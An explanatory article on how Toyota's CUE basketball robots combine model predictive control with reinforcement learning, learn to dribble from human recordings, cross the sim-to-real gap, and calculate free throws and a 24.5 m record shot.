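CUE7's balance is much harder to predict than its route over a flat, empty court, which may be why Toyota left balance to the learned part and the route to planning. A one-line equation describes how a rod with a weight on top balances, but CUE7 also swings its arms, bounces a ball and throws it, and the friction in its tyres and gears changes with wear and temperature. Toyota hasn't publicly explained how it chose to divide the work.

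There is good evidence for the risk that Seisanzai Japan describes. On a separate test platform, Toyota's engineers found that a gait could look stable in simulation while relying on rapidly oscillating commands, shuffling feet or abrupt leg movements that the real robot could hardly reproduce. Jeon and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a policy by RL alone. The policy learned to glide across the floor by vibrating the robot's ankles, which earned a high reward by exploiting the way the simulator calculates contact with the ground. When they used the same rewards to train a policy that built on MPC, the robot took proper steps.

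That comparison put RL at some disadvantage. Jeon and colleagues deliberately used few, simple rewards and left out the terms for foot placement and time in the air that engineers often add to prevent problems like gliding. They also judged that the gliding policy was unlikely to work on the real robot, and did not report trying it.

RL alone can balance a humanoid on wheels. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot*, Marot, Bi and colleagues (2026) put a Booster T1 robot on ordinary inline skates, which have no motors, and trained it without a planner or any recordings of human skaters. The policy worked on the physical robot without further training. The T1 kept its balance, withstood pushes and turned at speed. Toyota therefore probably could have done without MPC. But CUE7 is 2.19 m tall, almost twice the T1's height, so unexpected movements near the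 front row of spectators would be a bigger problem.

### Ways of joining the two methods

Toyota has not published CUE7's architecture, meaning which programs run on the robot, how often they run, and which one determines the final motor commands. The announcement from リョーサン菱洋 (Ryosan Ryoyo) about the onboard computer does not describe it either. Other robotics groups have published several ways of combining model predictive control and reinforcement learning, and CUE7 may use one of these, a mixture, or something else.

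One way is to have the planner direct the policy. MPC computes where the body and limbs should go, and the policy produces the motor commands to get them there without a fall. Jeon and colleagues describe an earlier walking-robot controller, by Jenelten and colleagues, in which the policy learned to follow the body movements and footholds that MPC predicted. Training took weeks, even though the planner updated only two or three times a second. For CUE7, such a planner might set the route and the lean for each turn, while the policy kept the robot upright. This arrangement most closely matches Seisanzai Japan's description.

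Jeon and colleagues themselves let the two methods work side by side. MPC and the policy each compute a torque for the leg joints 100 times a second, and the robot uses

torque = torque from MPC + λ × torque from the policy

with λ set to 0.1. When training begins, the policy therefore has little influence and the robot moves almost as it would under MPC alone. The policy then learns where corrections pay off. In simulation it widened the range of forward and backward speeds that the robot could follow by about 78 per cent compared with MPC alone. It also stopped the knees from knocking together in fast turns, which the planner had no rule against, and coped with uneven ground that it had never met in training.

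Just before a foot touched down, the policy's corrective torques pointed almost exactly opposite to those from MPC. Jeon and colleagues also showed the combined controller walking forwards, sideways and in turns on the real MIT Humanoid, but they kept these tests gentle to protect the robot. The better results in speed and on rough ground come from simulation. Training took three to four hours, compared with about 30 minutes for RL alone.

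If CUE7 works this way, "balance adjustment" would mean a learned correction added to a planned movement. The planner might account for the robot's weight and the swing of the arm, for instance, while the policy corrects for errors in the model.

Li and colleagues use MPC only as a coach. During training, it predicts how the robot's centre of mass, momentum and contact forces should develop, and the policy earns extra reward for staying close to these predictions. For the centre of mass, the reward is

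*r* = exp(−Σ α*ⱼ* *e*ⱼ² / σ²)

where *e*ⱼ is the distance between the robot's actual centre of mass and one of five earlier predictions for the same moment, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls off with distance. The weights α*ⱼ* run from 0.5 for the most recent prediction down to 0.03 for the oldest, because a prediction made long in advance is less reliable. After training, the planner is no longer needed and the robot runs on the policy alone.

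The coaching reduced the typical error in forward speed from 0.161 m/s with RL alone to 0.128 m/s. In one direction, it also raised the strongest push the robot could survive from 350 to 450 newtons. For pushes from one side, Li and colleagues report 100 newtons in one table and 250 in another for what appears to be the same policy, against 125 for RL alone, so their claim that the coached policies did better in every direction is doubtful. The clearest gain came in simulated box-pushing, where the policy trained by RL alone stalled from the start and the coached one moved the box. On the real robot, the coached policy pushed a loaded cart of 290 kg, more than eight times the robot's weight.

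A controller like this could also be called hybrid, but it matches CUE7 less well. Seisanzai Japan writes that MPC plans CUE7's movement paths, which suggests that the planner still runs during a performance.

Learning can also improve the planner itself. In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) recorded a simulated humanoid's movements, compared the cost that MPC predicted with the actual cost, and adjusted the planner's parameters to bring the two closer. MPC still gave all the commands. In tests done only in simulation, the robot walked better and was better at withstanding pushes and errors in the model than with parameters tuned by hand.

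The choice matters for Seisanzai Japan's claim that the hybrid makes CUE7 safe. Reiter and colleagues list among MPC's strengths that it can guarantee staying within limits, to the extent that its model is correct. That guarantee covers the commands that MPC computes. If a policy then adds its own torque, or carries out the plan, the final command can exceed a limit that the plan respected. Engineers can keep the policy's share small, as Jeon and colleagues did with λ, or add a separate check that blocks dangerous commands. It is unknown whether Toyota does either.

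### What the engineers still decide by hand

With either method, engineers still have to describe the task. For MPC, they choose the model, the length of the plan, the limits and the weights in the cost function. Jeon and colleagues also fixed the MIT Humanoid's step cycle at 0.8 seconds, with the left and right feet half a cycle apart, and specified the curve along which each foot rises and comes down. Their controller determined how the body moved within that fixed step timing.

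These settings can also be useful after training. When the robot's feet caught on steps in the simulated ground, Jeon and colleagues raised the planner's stride height from 7.5 to 15 cm, and the learned part adapted without retraining. A policy trained by RL alone may not have a setting like this to change.

In RL, the engineers choose what the policy senses, what it controls, which conditions it meets in simulation and, most importantly, the rewards. Even the simple reward set that Jeon and colleagues used had ten terms. The robot gained up to 10 points for following the requested speed, lost 1 for a collision between its own limbs, and lost 100 if an attempt ended in a fall. Small changes to such weights can produce a very different way of walking, and with many terms it is hard to tell which one is responsible. Toyota's engineers found rewards for dribbling so hard to write by hand that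 they used recordings of people instead.

A hybrid requires both kinds of decisions, plus others about how the two parts fit together, such as the value of λ. Even setting the stiffness of the joints requires judgement. Themis has motors with little gearing, and a common formula gave a hip stiffness of about 455. Li and colleagues set it to about 35 because stiffer settings made the hips and knees chatter badly on the real robot.

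## How a robot learns to dribble

A dribbling robot has to control a ball that it touches for only a moment at a time. In Toyota's interview, Takahiro Ito and Mitsuki Morita describe how they taught their legged test platform to dribble as well as walk. Toyota has published no comparable account of how CUE7 learned to dribble.

Ito gives two reasons why dribbling is harder than walking. The ball keeps moving on its own, so the controller has to allow for the ball's motion as well as the robot's. The timing is also much less flexible. A walking robot can put a foot down slightly early or late and make up for it with the next step, but a dribbling robot misses the ball if its hand is late.

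### What each push has to do

A ball loses some of its speed every time it hits the floor. The coefficient of restitution, *e*, is the speed just after the bounce divided by the speed just before it. For a ball dropped from rest,

*e* = √(rebound height / drop height)

FIBA's *Official Basketball Rules 2026* (2026) require a ball dropped from about 1.80 m to bounce back to between 1.035 and 1.085 m, so *e* is between 0.76 and 0.78. If nobody pushes it, a ball with *e* = 0.77 dropped from 1 m bounces back to 59 cm, then 35 cm, then 21 cm.

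To keep the ball bouncing to the same height *H*, the hand has to replace the energy that the floor takes away. For a ball of mass *m*, that energy is

*W* = *mgH*(1/*e*² − 1)

With *m* = 0.6 kg, *H* = 1 m and *e* = 0.77, *W* is about 4 joules, enough to lift the ball 69 cm.

If the hand meets the ball at the top of its bounce and pushes it down through 20 cm, delivering 4 joules takes an average force of 20 newtons, about the weight of a 2 kg bag of flour. If the force is constant, the ball leaves the hand at about 4.2 m/s, hits the floor at 5.75 m/s, rebounds at 4.4 m/s and rises to 1 m again. The push lasts just under a tenth of a second and the whole cycle about 0.7 seconds, so the hand touches the ball for only about a seventh of the time. Players lengthen the contact by meeting the ball on its way up and letting the hand rise with it.

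A small error in the push grows large by the time the ball returns. If the hand pushes 2 degrees away from the vertical, the ball comes back about 9 cm to one side, ignoring spin and floor friction. If the hand simply repeated the same movement, the ball would drift further with every bounce.

The ball's height varies too. The same push would return one legal ball to 97 cm and another to 101 cm. Writing about CUE5, Toyota Times noted that each bounce differs slightly with the air pressure in the ball and the state of the court, and that people adjust without noticing. CUE5's software therefore chose the hand's movement separately for each bounce.

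### Why the engineers stopped writing the rewards by hand

To teach the robot to walk, Ito and Morita simulated thousands of copies of it at once. Within one to two hours of training, the simulated robots could balance and walk, and the engineers then trained them to move stably forwards, backwards and through turns. They could write the rewards themselves because walking depends mainly on the robot's own body and because they could borrow from plenty of earlier research.

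A reward for dribbling, by contrast, has to measure how fast and in which direction the ball leaves the hand, and how well the hand stays with the ball during contact. Morita said that these qualities were hard to quantify and that adjusting the rewards manually took a lot of time. The resulting motions also tended to look unnatural.

A robot can learn to dribble unnaturally if engineers reward it only for returning the ball to hip height, because slapping the ball with a stiff arm may earn as many points as pushing it with a relaxed wrist. Toyota doesn't describe its robot's unnatural dribbles, but *SkillMimic* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with tossing a ball in simulation. A humanoid trained without a reward for the right contacts steadied the ball with its head and its other hand.

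Ito and Morita used motion capture to record people's joint positions and angles as they dribbled. This gave them an example of good dribbling to compare with the robot's movements, so they didn't have to define good dribbling themselves.

### Fitting a person's movement to a robot

Before the robot could use the recording, Toyota's engineers had to convert the joint angles and speeds to match the robot's skeleton and the range of its joints.

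Copying the angles would often put the hand in the wrong place. If a person's 25 cm forearm swings down 30 degrees from the horizontal, the wrist drops 12.5 cm. On a robot with a 35 cm forearm, the same swing lowers the wrist by 17.5 cm. The robot may also be unable to make some human movements, because its wrist bends less far or its shoulder has fewer joints.

Toyota doesn't explain its conversion in detail. In *HumanX*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this for a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid about 1.3 m tall. They filmed a person with an iPhone and used software to estimate the person's 3D pose. A second program matched points on the person's body to points on the robot, scaled the skeleton to the robot's proportions, and searched for joint angles that put the robot's limbs in matching positions.

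The timing may need to change as well, because gravity is the same whatever the robot's height. If a tall robot bounces the ball to 1.25 m instead of 1 m and lengthens its push in proportion, each cycle takes about 12 per cent longer. A recording of a shorter person would run too fast for the ball. Toyota doesn't say whether its engineers had to correct for this.

### A reward for imitation

Training then gave the robot a higher reward the closer its motion came to the converted recording. Toyota hasn't published the formula. Researchers who train robots by imitation typically use something like

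*r* = exp(−λ Σ (*q*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)²)

where *q*ⱼ is the angle of the robot's joint *j* at this moment, *p*ⱼ is the angle of the same joint in the recording, and λ sets how strict the comparison is. The sum runs over all the joints. It has the same shape as the reward that Li and colleagues used to keep a walking robot close to a planner's predictions.

If every joint matches the recording, the robot gets the maximum reward of 1. With λ = 2, an elbow that is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off lowers the reward only to 0.98. At 0.5 radians it falls to 0.61, and at 1 radian to 0.14. The robot therefore loses almost no reward if it departs slightly from the recording to reach a ball that has bounced a little to one side.

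A robot could score well on this formula while the ball rolled away. Zhao and colleagues therefore multiplied five scores, which measured the body's movement, the ball's movement, their positions relative to each other, the smoothness of the motion, and whether the right things were touching. If the robot scores 0.9 for body movement and 0.1 for ball movement, the average of those two scores is 0.5, but their product is 0.09.

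Multiplying the scores greatly improved accuracy. Zhao and colleagues counted a moment of the simulation as accurate if the body was within 10 cm of the recording, the ball was within 20 cm, and the contacts were correct. On a small set of basketball skills, 82.4 per cent of moments met this standard when they multiplied the scores, compared with 7.5 per cent when they did not. Without multiplication, the simulation copied the person's body more closely, with a typical error of 4 cm instead of 6 cm, but the ball was on average 1.7 m from where it should have been.

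Toyota's engineers also used the timing of each contact in the human data to teach the robot when to touch the ball. Zhao and colleagues used a contact score for a similar purpose. It divides the scene into the hands, the rest of the body and the ball, and measures whether the same parts are touching at each moment as in the recording. Without this score, accuracy on the basketball skills fell to 13.6 per cent.

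The recording is the standard for scoring during training, but the trained policy chooses its commands from what the robot senses rather than replaying the recording. On Toyota's test platform, this included the position of the ball, which a camera on the robot's head tracked. If the ball came back off-centre, the policy could move the hand to meet it, even though the recorded person had not made that movement.

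According to Ito, the resulting dribble was natural and the real robot could reproduce it. Toyota doesn't give a success rate or say how many bounces the robot managed in a row, so the result is hard to compare with those of other robots.

### From simulation to the real robot

The walking experiment shows how large the sim-to-real gap can be. After one or two hours of training, the simulated robots walked, but the real one did not walk stably at first. The engineers tested each newly trained version on the hardware. When it failed, they guessed at a cause, made a change, and trained and tested again. Morita said that getting the real robot to walk turned out to be much harder than getting the simulated one to walk stably.

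Two remedies worked for walking. One was domain randomization, or varying the conditions in the simulation. Ito and Morita added noise to the simulated readings of the joint angles and of the body's tilt and movement, and they changed the floor's friction at random. A policy trained on only one floor may depend on that floor's exact grip. Training on thousands of slightly different floors makes it more likely that the real floor falls within the range the policy can handle.

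Too much variation can make training harder, because the policy has to do reasonably well in many situations instead of perfectly in one. Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation in which the robot caught a pass and shot the ball. When they disturbed the starting positions and applied random forces during training, success fell from 93.4 to 86.8 per cent with the original pass and target, but rose from 4.9 to 13.5 per cent with passes and targets the robot had not practised. Practising with many variations of the recorded movement helped far more and, together with a further training step, raised success in new situations to 64.7 per cent.

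The other remedy, which Toyota calls "Real2Sim", was to make the simulation more accurate. The engineers sent commands to the robot's real joints and recorded how the angles changed. Then they adjusted four properties of the simulated joints until the simulated joints moved the same way. The properties were static friction, which holds a joint still until the motor pushes hard enough; dynamic friction, which resists the joint once it is moving; viscous friction, which grows with speed; and inertia, which makes the joint slow to start and stop.

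They found the values by black-box optimization. A program picks a set of values, runs the simulation, compares the simulated movement with the real one, and uses the result to pick the next set. The program needs no equation for how each value affects the movement, which helps because the four properties can have similar effects. For example, a joint may lag because of friction or inertia, and it takes several different movements to tell which.

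Such details matter even more in dribbling, where each push lasts a tenth of a second. If the arm starts moving 20 milliseconds later than it did in simulation, it misses a fifth of the push.

### Seeing the ball late

Morita said the biggest problem with dribbling on the real robot was perceiving the ball. A simulator has the ball's exact position and speed at every moment, but the real robot had to estimate them from camera images, which introduced errors and took time.

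A ball at 4 m/s travels 20 cm in the 50 milliseconds a picture takes to reach the controller. The controller could allow for this by assuming that the ball has kept going in the same direction, except near the floor, where the ball may have bounced in that time. Suppose the camera sees the ball 10 cm above the floor, moving down at 4 m/s. It hits the floor after 25 milliseconds and rebounds at about 3.1 m/s. When the picture reaches the controller, the ball is nearly 8 cm above the floor and rising, but a straight-line prediction puts it 10 cm below the floor.

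Toyota's engineers measured the camera's errors and delay by comparing its estimates with motion capture. They added the same errors and delay to the simulation, so that the simulated robots practised with the flawed information the real robot would get. This enabled the real robot to dribble. A policy trained this way can learn how the ball bounces and move the hand towards where the ball will be.

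Wang and colleagues dealt with imperfect information in another way. They first trained a "teacher" policy with full access to the simulator's data. A "student" policy then learned the same task using only the readings available on the real robot, partly from its own rewards and partly by copying the teacher. For some skills, they tracked the ball with motion-capture cameras around the room. Because the robot or a person sometimes blocked the cameras' view, they occasionally withheld the ball's position during training. Without that practice, the real robot could collapse when the signal dropped out.

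Football robots need similar help. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* describes a controller trained with uncertainty about the ball. It estimated the ball's position with 46 per cent less error than a controller based on fixed rules, and kicked successfully about 90 per cent of the time from the front part of the field. The two controllers also differed in other ways, so the uncertainty in training may account for only part of the improvement.

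Even with good information about where the ball is, a simulator can get the contact wrong. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) tested a policy on a real Unitree G1, with 20 trials for each of four football skills. The robot took 1.84 seconds to stop a rolling ball, compared with 0.78 seconds in simulation, and the ball travelled 1.07 m after the first touch instead of 0.31 m. One likely reason is that the simulated ball was rigid. A real ball is filled with air and compresses when hit, which changes how long the contact lasts and how fast the ball leaves.

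*Learning Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) addresses part of this problem by fitting the simulated ball's friction and restitution to measurements from dropping a real football, then varying the fitted values during training. Toyota doesn't mention doing the same for its basketball. This may have mattered less there because a hand pushes the ball for much longer than a foot kicks it, so a small error in the force has time to show up in the ball's movement before the hand lets go.

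### Basketball in simulation

Animated characters learned to dribble long before robots did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Deep reinforcement learning makes basketball video games look more realistic* describes work that Libin Liu and Jessica Hodgins presented in August 2018. After millions of attempts, their characters could dribble between their legs and behind their backs and switch hands.

Liu and Hodgins also began with motion capture, but they recorded only the people, because the ball's movement was difficult to record accurately. They used a computer search to work out the path the ball had most probably taken, given how the hands moved. The character first learned to move around, and then to control the ball with its arms and hands. According to Liu, training these skills separately works for dribbling because the ball hardly affects the player's balance. He expected football to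 be harder, since a player has to balance on one leg to kick.

Zhao and colleagues had better data, 35 minutes of basketball recordings that captured both the player and the ball. They trained one policy to perform several skills, and it succeeded at dribbling forwards in 79.6 per cent of attempts. The rate was 68.5 per cent when they replaced their reward with an older style of reward that also compares the motion directly with a recording. It was 13.6 per cent with an adversarial reward, in which a second neural network scores how closely the movement resembles the recordings. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this score is too coarse for precise contact with a ball. Toyota's reward appears to compare motion directly, since it rises as the robot's motion approaches the reference.

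The same policy succeeded in 97.9 per cent of its shots and 99.1 per cent of its layups, in which a player runs up and releases the ball close to the basket. Dribbling was probably harder because it needs several good contacts in a row. If each contact succeeded 98 per cent of the time, ten in a row would succeed about 82 per cent of the time.

Shooting can become harder to learn than dribbling when recordings are scarce. *SkillMimic-V2* (2025) found that earlier methods handled dribbling reasonably well but struggled with shots and layups when the demonstrations were few and noisy. A dribble returns to roughly the same position with every bounce, so a short recording shows how to continue from almost any point, whereas a recording of a shot ends without repeating. The improved method learned each skill from a single noisy recording, though it needed 1.3 billion samples of simulated practice,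 which took about 24 hours on one graphics card. At 50 samples a second, a real robot would have needed about ten months of nonstop practice.

Players also have to switch between skills. *Learning to Ball* (Xu, 2025) combined separate policies so that a simulated player could shoot right after dribbling, catch a pass and shoot, or grab a rebound and score. The transitions are the hard part because there is no obvious target for how the body should move between a dribble and a shot. The method did not need recordings of the ball's path.

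### Basketball on a physical robot

Tangermann reported in *This Video of a Robot Playing Basketball Is EXTREMELY Impressive* that a Hong Kong University of Science and Technology team released a video in November 2025 of a physical G1 dribbling, taking jump shots and pivoting away from a person trying to block it. *HumanX*, by Wang and colleagues on the same team, reported measured results in early 2026.

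| Study | Skill | Tested on | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Dribbling forwards | Simulated humanoid | 79.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Dribbling | Real G1, no sensing of the ball | 8 of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Jump shot | Real G1, no sensing of the ball | 8 of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Layup | Real G1, no sensing of the ball | 7 of 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | Picking up the ball | Real G1, no sensing of the ball | 10 of 10 |
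| Wang and colleagues | Catching and passing | Real G1, motion capture | 41 of 50 |

The robot learned each skill from a single video of a person. For dribbling, jump shots and layups, it relied entirely on readings from its own body, with no camera or other sensor to follow the ball. This avoids the errors and delays that troubled Toyota's engineers, but a robot that can't see the ball is unlikely to recover it after a bad bounce.

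To succeed in these tests, the robot had to complete the movement without dropping the ball or falling. It did not have to score, so the "8 of 10" for the jump shot is not a shooting percentage. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since eight successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 45 and 97 per cent.

For catching and passing, 14 motion-capture cameras tracked the ball in a space 5 m square. At its best, the robot completed more than ten catches and passes in a row with a human partner. In an arena show, the robot would have to find the ball with its own sensors over a much larger area. Toyota's test platform had already dribbled with a camera on its head, but without a published success rate, it is impossible to tell which robot dribbled more reliably.

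### From the test platform to CUE7

Ito said the team was working to bring the dribbling from the test platform to CUE, and would begin by installing the new learning framework and refining it until it worked reliably on the real robot. He did not say which CUE model he meant. The interview is undated but must be from after November 2024, when he joined Toyota.

Several things suggest that the dribbling research was meant for CUE7. Ticong reports that Toyota describes the robot's controller as partly based on reinforcement learning. Toyota Times wrote that the team taught CUE7 to dribble "with smooth, human-like movements", which is what imitating people should produce. According to リョーサン菱洋 (Ryosan Ryoyo), Toyota also wanted CUE7's onboard computer partly for its dribbling research.

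This makes it likely that CUE7's dribbling came at least partly from Ito and Morita's work, but Toyota hasn't confirmed it. The dribbling alone is weak evidence of this, since CUE5 could already dribble in 2021. When Seisanzai Japan explained what reinforcement learning does in CUE7, it mentioned balance but not the ball.

The engineers could not transfer the trained policy directly to CUE7, which has different motors, arms of a different size and wheels instead of walking feet. They would have to fit the recorded movements to its skeleton, measure its joints and test how well its sensors follow the ball. They could reuse the recordings and the method.

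CUE7 should have little trouble balancing on its wheels while it dribbles on the spot. Pushing the ball down also pushes the robot's hand up. If the hand is 40 cm in front of the axle, the push from the earlier example would start a simplified 74 kg robot tipping backwards at about 0.6 degrees per second. The wheels can correct that before the next bounce. The swing of the arm probably disturbs the robot's balance more than the ball does.

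## How the shot is calculated and thrown

Once the ball leaves the robot's hand, only gravity and the air act on it, so the robot can't correct a shot the way it can correct a dribble on the next bounce. It therefore has to find the rim, calculate the speed and direction that will take the ball there, and move its joints so that its hand has that speed and direction at release.

Toyota has not explained how CUE7 calculates and throws its shot. The physics of a free throw is the same for any robot, though, and Toyota has described CUE6's record throw from 24.55 m in some detail.

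### Facing the basket

Nomi explained how CUE6 aims in an interview with Hunter, in *Lethal Shooter and a robot shooter*. A camera in the chest locates the goal, and the robot turns on its wheels until it faces the goal directly. It then measures the distance and chooses a body movement that throws the ball that far. Because it turns first, it only has to adjust the throw for distance, even when it stands off to one side of the basket.

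According to Inquirer's *Toyota robot can't slam dunk but shoots a mean 3-pointer* (2019), CUE3 similarly used sensors on its torso to compute the basket's position in three dimensions, then adjusted the motors in its arm and knees accordingly. CUE6 also kept a map of its surroundings and tracked its position on that map, which Nomi compared to how self-driving cars navigate.

### The speed a free throw needs

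Let *d* be the horizontal distance from the point of release to the centre of the rim, and *h* the height of the rim above that point. The ball leaves the hand at speed *v* and at an angle θ above the horizontal. If we ignore the air, then after *t* seconds it has travelled

*x* = *vt* cos θ

forwards and

*y* = *vt* sin θ − ½*gt*²

upwards. To go in, it must be at *x* = *d* and *y* = *h* at the same moment. The first equation gives the time of arrival, *t* = *d* / (*v* cos θ). Putting this into the second gives

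*h* = *d* tan θ − *gd*² / (2*v*² cos²θ)

and solving for the speed gives

*v*² = *gd*² / (2 cos²θ (*d* tan θ − *h*))

For a free throw, *d* is 4.225 m if the ball leaves the hand directly above the line. Toyota has not published CUE7's release height. If we assume 2.2 m, about the robot's own height, the rim is 0.85 m higher. With θ = 50 degrees,

*v*² = 9.81 × 4.225² / (2 × 0.413 × (5.035 − 0.85)) = 50.6

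so *v* is about 7.1 m/s. The ball rises to 3.7 m above the floor and reaches the rim after 0.92 seconds. If the robot reached up and let go at 2.5 m instead, 6.9 m/s would be enough.

### How small the errors must be

If the robot throws 1 per cent too fast, at 7.19 m/s, the ball takes 0.938 seconds to come back down to rim height. It moves forwards at 4.62 m/s, so in that time it covers 4.33 m, about 11 cm too far.

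The rim is 45 cm across on the inside and a men's ball is about 24.2 cm across, which seems to leave plenty of room. But the ball comes in at a slant, and from its direction of travel the rim looks like a narrow ellipse. The angle φ at which it comes down follows from the equations above:

tan φ = tan θ − 2*h*/*d*

For this free throw, φ is about 38 degrees. A ball descending at that angle needs a horizontal opening of 24.2 / sin 38°, or about 39 cm. The rim is 45 cm wide, which leaves 6 cm of clearance, or 3 cm each way.

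An error of 11 cm is therefore far too large for a shot to go in without touching the rim. To stay within 3 cm, the robot must get the speed right to within about 0.3 per cent, or 0.02 m/s. Many balls that touch the rim still drop in, and others go in off the backboard, so a robot can score with larger errors, but not reliably.

A steeper throw gives the ball more room. The same calculation for three release angles gives:

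| Release angle | Speed needed | Leeway each way | Effect of throwing 1% too fast | Effect of throwing 1 degree too steeply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 7.12 m/s | 3.0 cm | 11 cm long | less than 1 cm long |
| 55° | 7.17 m/s | 5.6 cm | 10 cm long | 4 cm short |
| 60° | 7.36 m/s | 7.4 cm | 10 cm long | 7 cm short |

Raising the launch angle from 50 to 55 degrees nearly doubles the leeway and takes hardly any extra speed, but it makes the distance more sensitive to errors in the angle, as the last column shows. The throw needs the least speed at about 50 degrees, and near that angle a small error barely changes the distance. At 60 degrees, one degree of error uses up the whole leeway. The best angle therefore depends on whether a particular robot is worse at controlling speed or launch angle.

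An error of one degree to the left or right moves a free throw about 7 cm to the side, which leaves just about enough room for a throw of exactly the right length to go in without touching the rim. From the three-point line, the same error moves the ball 12 cm, and it hits the rim. This fits Nomi's remark that one degree of error in the shooting motion would spoil CUE2's three-pointer, although he didn't say which angle he meant.

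The speed of a three-pointer has to be right to about 0.3 per cent, much the same as for a free throw. A ball thrown 1 per cent too fast from 6.75 m goes 15 cm too far, compared with 11 cm for a free throw. But at the same release angle it also comes down more steeply, so it has nearly 5 cm of leeway instead of 3.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

The formula leaves out air resistance, which matters even on a free throw. With a drag coefficient of 0.5, roughly that of a smooth sphere at this speed, the ball in the example would land about 40 cm short, so the robot would have to throw about 4 per cent harder.

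An error of this kind is easy to remove because it is nearly the same every time. The engineers can run a few test throws, see where the balls land and raise the speed. They can correct a camera that always reads the distance 5 cm too long, or an arm that always stops a degree early, in the same way.

Variation from one throw to the next, which Toyota's engineers had to fight on CUE3, is harder to deal with. In the free-throw example, if the robot has shifted 3 cm, it has no leeway left before it throws. If a motor delivers 1 per cent less torque throughout the swing and nothing corrects for it, the hand ends up about half a per cent slower and the ball lands 5 cm short. A temporary power failure also made CUE3 slump over just after a missed shot at a demonstration in April 2019, Inquirer reported.

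Nomi told Hunter that the ball, the venue and the temperature are always different, and that people's ability to adapt impressed him. He thought his team could make a robot shoot more precisely at the centre of the goal, but coping with a different ball, a new place or a shot on the run was still hard.

### From the joints to the ball

When a joint turns at ω radians per second, a point at distance *r* from it moves at a speed of ω*r*, at right angles to the line between the point and the joint. If the elbow alone threw the free throw, with the ball 45 cm away from it, the elbow would have to turn at 7.1 / 0.45 = 15.8 radians per second, or about 900 degrees per second, to release the ball at 7.1 m/s.

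A robot's shoulder, elbow, wrist and knees can each add some velocity to the hand. These velocities add as vectors, so their directions matter as well as their sizes. Many combinations give the same total, and the software has to pick one that keeps every motor within its speed and load limits and keeps the robot standing.

The release must also be timed precisely. In the example with the elbow, the direction of the hand's movement turns by almost a degree every millisecond. The hand may also still be speeding up. If it accelerates steadily from rest to 7.1 m/s in 0.2 seconds, letting go one millisecond early reduces the ball's speed by half a per cent, which adds another 5 cm of error at the rim. Releasing the ball when the hand is at its fastest is safer because the speed barely changes around that moment. A ball that merely rests against the hand tends to leave then, since it carries on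 when the hand begins to slow down.

Toyota's team tried to find a good combination of joint movements by copying a human shooter. According to Toyota, Alex Kirk, who played for Alvark Tokyo, agreed to let the team simulate his shooting form when they were building CUE2. Nomi later told Hunter that this hadn't worked because the robot's body was too different. For example, the movement put too much torque on the knees, and the robot couldn't hold its posture. The team ended up looking for the best way for the robot's own body to shoot.

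Imitation did work for dribbling on Toyota's test platform, where the engineers adapted recordings to the robot and used them to train a policy. But Nomi mentions only videos when describing the attempt with Kirk.

### How far CUE6 had to throw

Work on the long shot began well before the record in September 2024. According to Toyota's *Make the Ultra Long Shot, AI Basketball Robot CUE!* (2024), two new team members, Keinosuke Soda and Taiga Goto, spent about six months on it. Soda, a mechanical designer, had joined Toyota straight from university in 2023. Masatoshi Tsujimura, from automotive semiconductors, and Ryota Suwa, from vehicle safety systems, joined the project in April and May 2024.

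CUE's longest throw until then was 18 m, in 2021, and the target was 24.5 m. To work out how much faster the ball had to leave the hand, the engineers wrote a simulation of its flight that included drag and lift from the air. Drag slows the ball down. Lift, which comes from backspin, pushes the ball upwards at right angles to its path and keeps it in flight for longer.

Both forces change as the ball's speed and direction change, so the simple formula for a free throw no longer works. The engineers used Euler's method, which splits the flight into very short steps and treats the forces as constant during each one.

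For example, a ball that leaves the hand at 16.3 m/s and 45 degrees initially moves both forwards and upwards at 11.53 m/s. If drag at this speed slows it by 3 m/s² and lift accelerates it by 2 m/s², its total acceleration, including gravity, is −3.5 m/s² horizontally and −10.5 m/s² vertically. After a step of 0.01 seconds, the ball has moved 11.5 cm forwards and 11.5 cm up, and its forward and upward speeds have dropped to 11.49 and 11.42 m/s. The program recalculates drag and lift for the new speeds and takes the next step. After a little over two hundred steps, the ball is back at rim height, and the engineers can see how far it travelled. They repeat this with different starting speeds until the ball lands in the basket.

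According to Toyota, an 18 m throw needed a speed of 13.8 m/s and a 24.5 m throw needed 16.3 m/s. The longer throw was 18 per cent faster but required about 40 per cent more energy, 80 joules instead of 57. The free throw in the earlier example takes 15 joules.

Without air, a ball released 0.85 m below the rim would need at least 15.8 m/s to cover 24.5 m, only 3 per cent less than Toyota's figure of 16.3 m/s. With the drag of a smooth sphere and no lift, it would need considerably more than Toyota's figure. Backspin must therefore have made up for much of the drag, or the real ball had less drag than a smooth sphere, or both. The engineers were sensible to work out the two coefficients for their own ball, since a textbook value could have set the target speed several metres per second too high.

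### A spring in the elbow

An electric motor loses torque as it speeds up, because its rotation produces a voltage that opposes the supply. Near its top speed, it has little torque left to accelerate the arm. Soda's team therefore added a parallel elastic actuator, a spring that works alongside the motor, to the elbow of the throwing arm. The spring compresses when the elbow bends and pushes when the elbow straightens, so the motor has to supply less torque and can turn faster.

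The motor can compress the spring slowly before the throw, and the spring then releases the stored energy within a fraction of a second. A bow works the same way, storing energy as the archer draws it and then shooting the arrow faster than an arm could throw it.

Soda remembered many failures with the spring. The spring eventually helped bring the range to 23 m, but the team could not throw at full power because the motor kept stopping halfway through the throw.

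### The fault that appeared only during a throw

The stoppages began when the engineers changed the motor driver (the circuit that feeds the motor) and raised its maximum current to 100 amperes. The driver lost communication with the joint's encoder.

Tsujimura wanted to look at the signal with an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time. But the fault occurred only during a throw, so he had to take the measurement with probes attached to a swinging arm. Nobody he asked had done that before. He and his colleagues designed a special holder and a route for the wires, and they recorded the signal as it failed.

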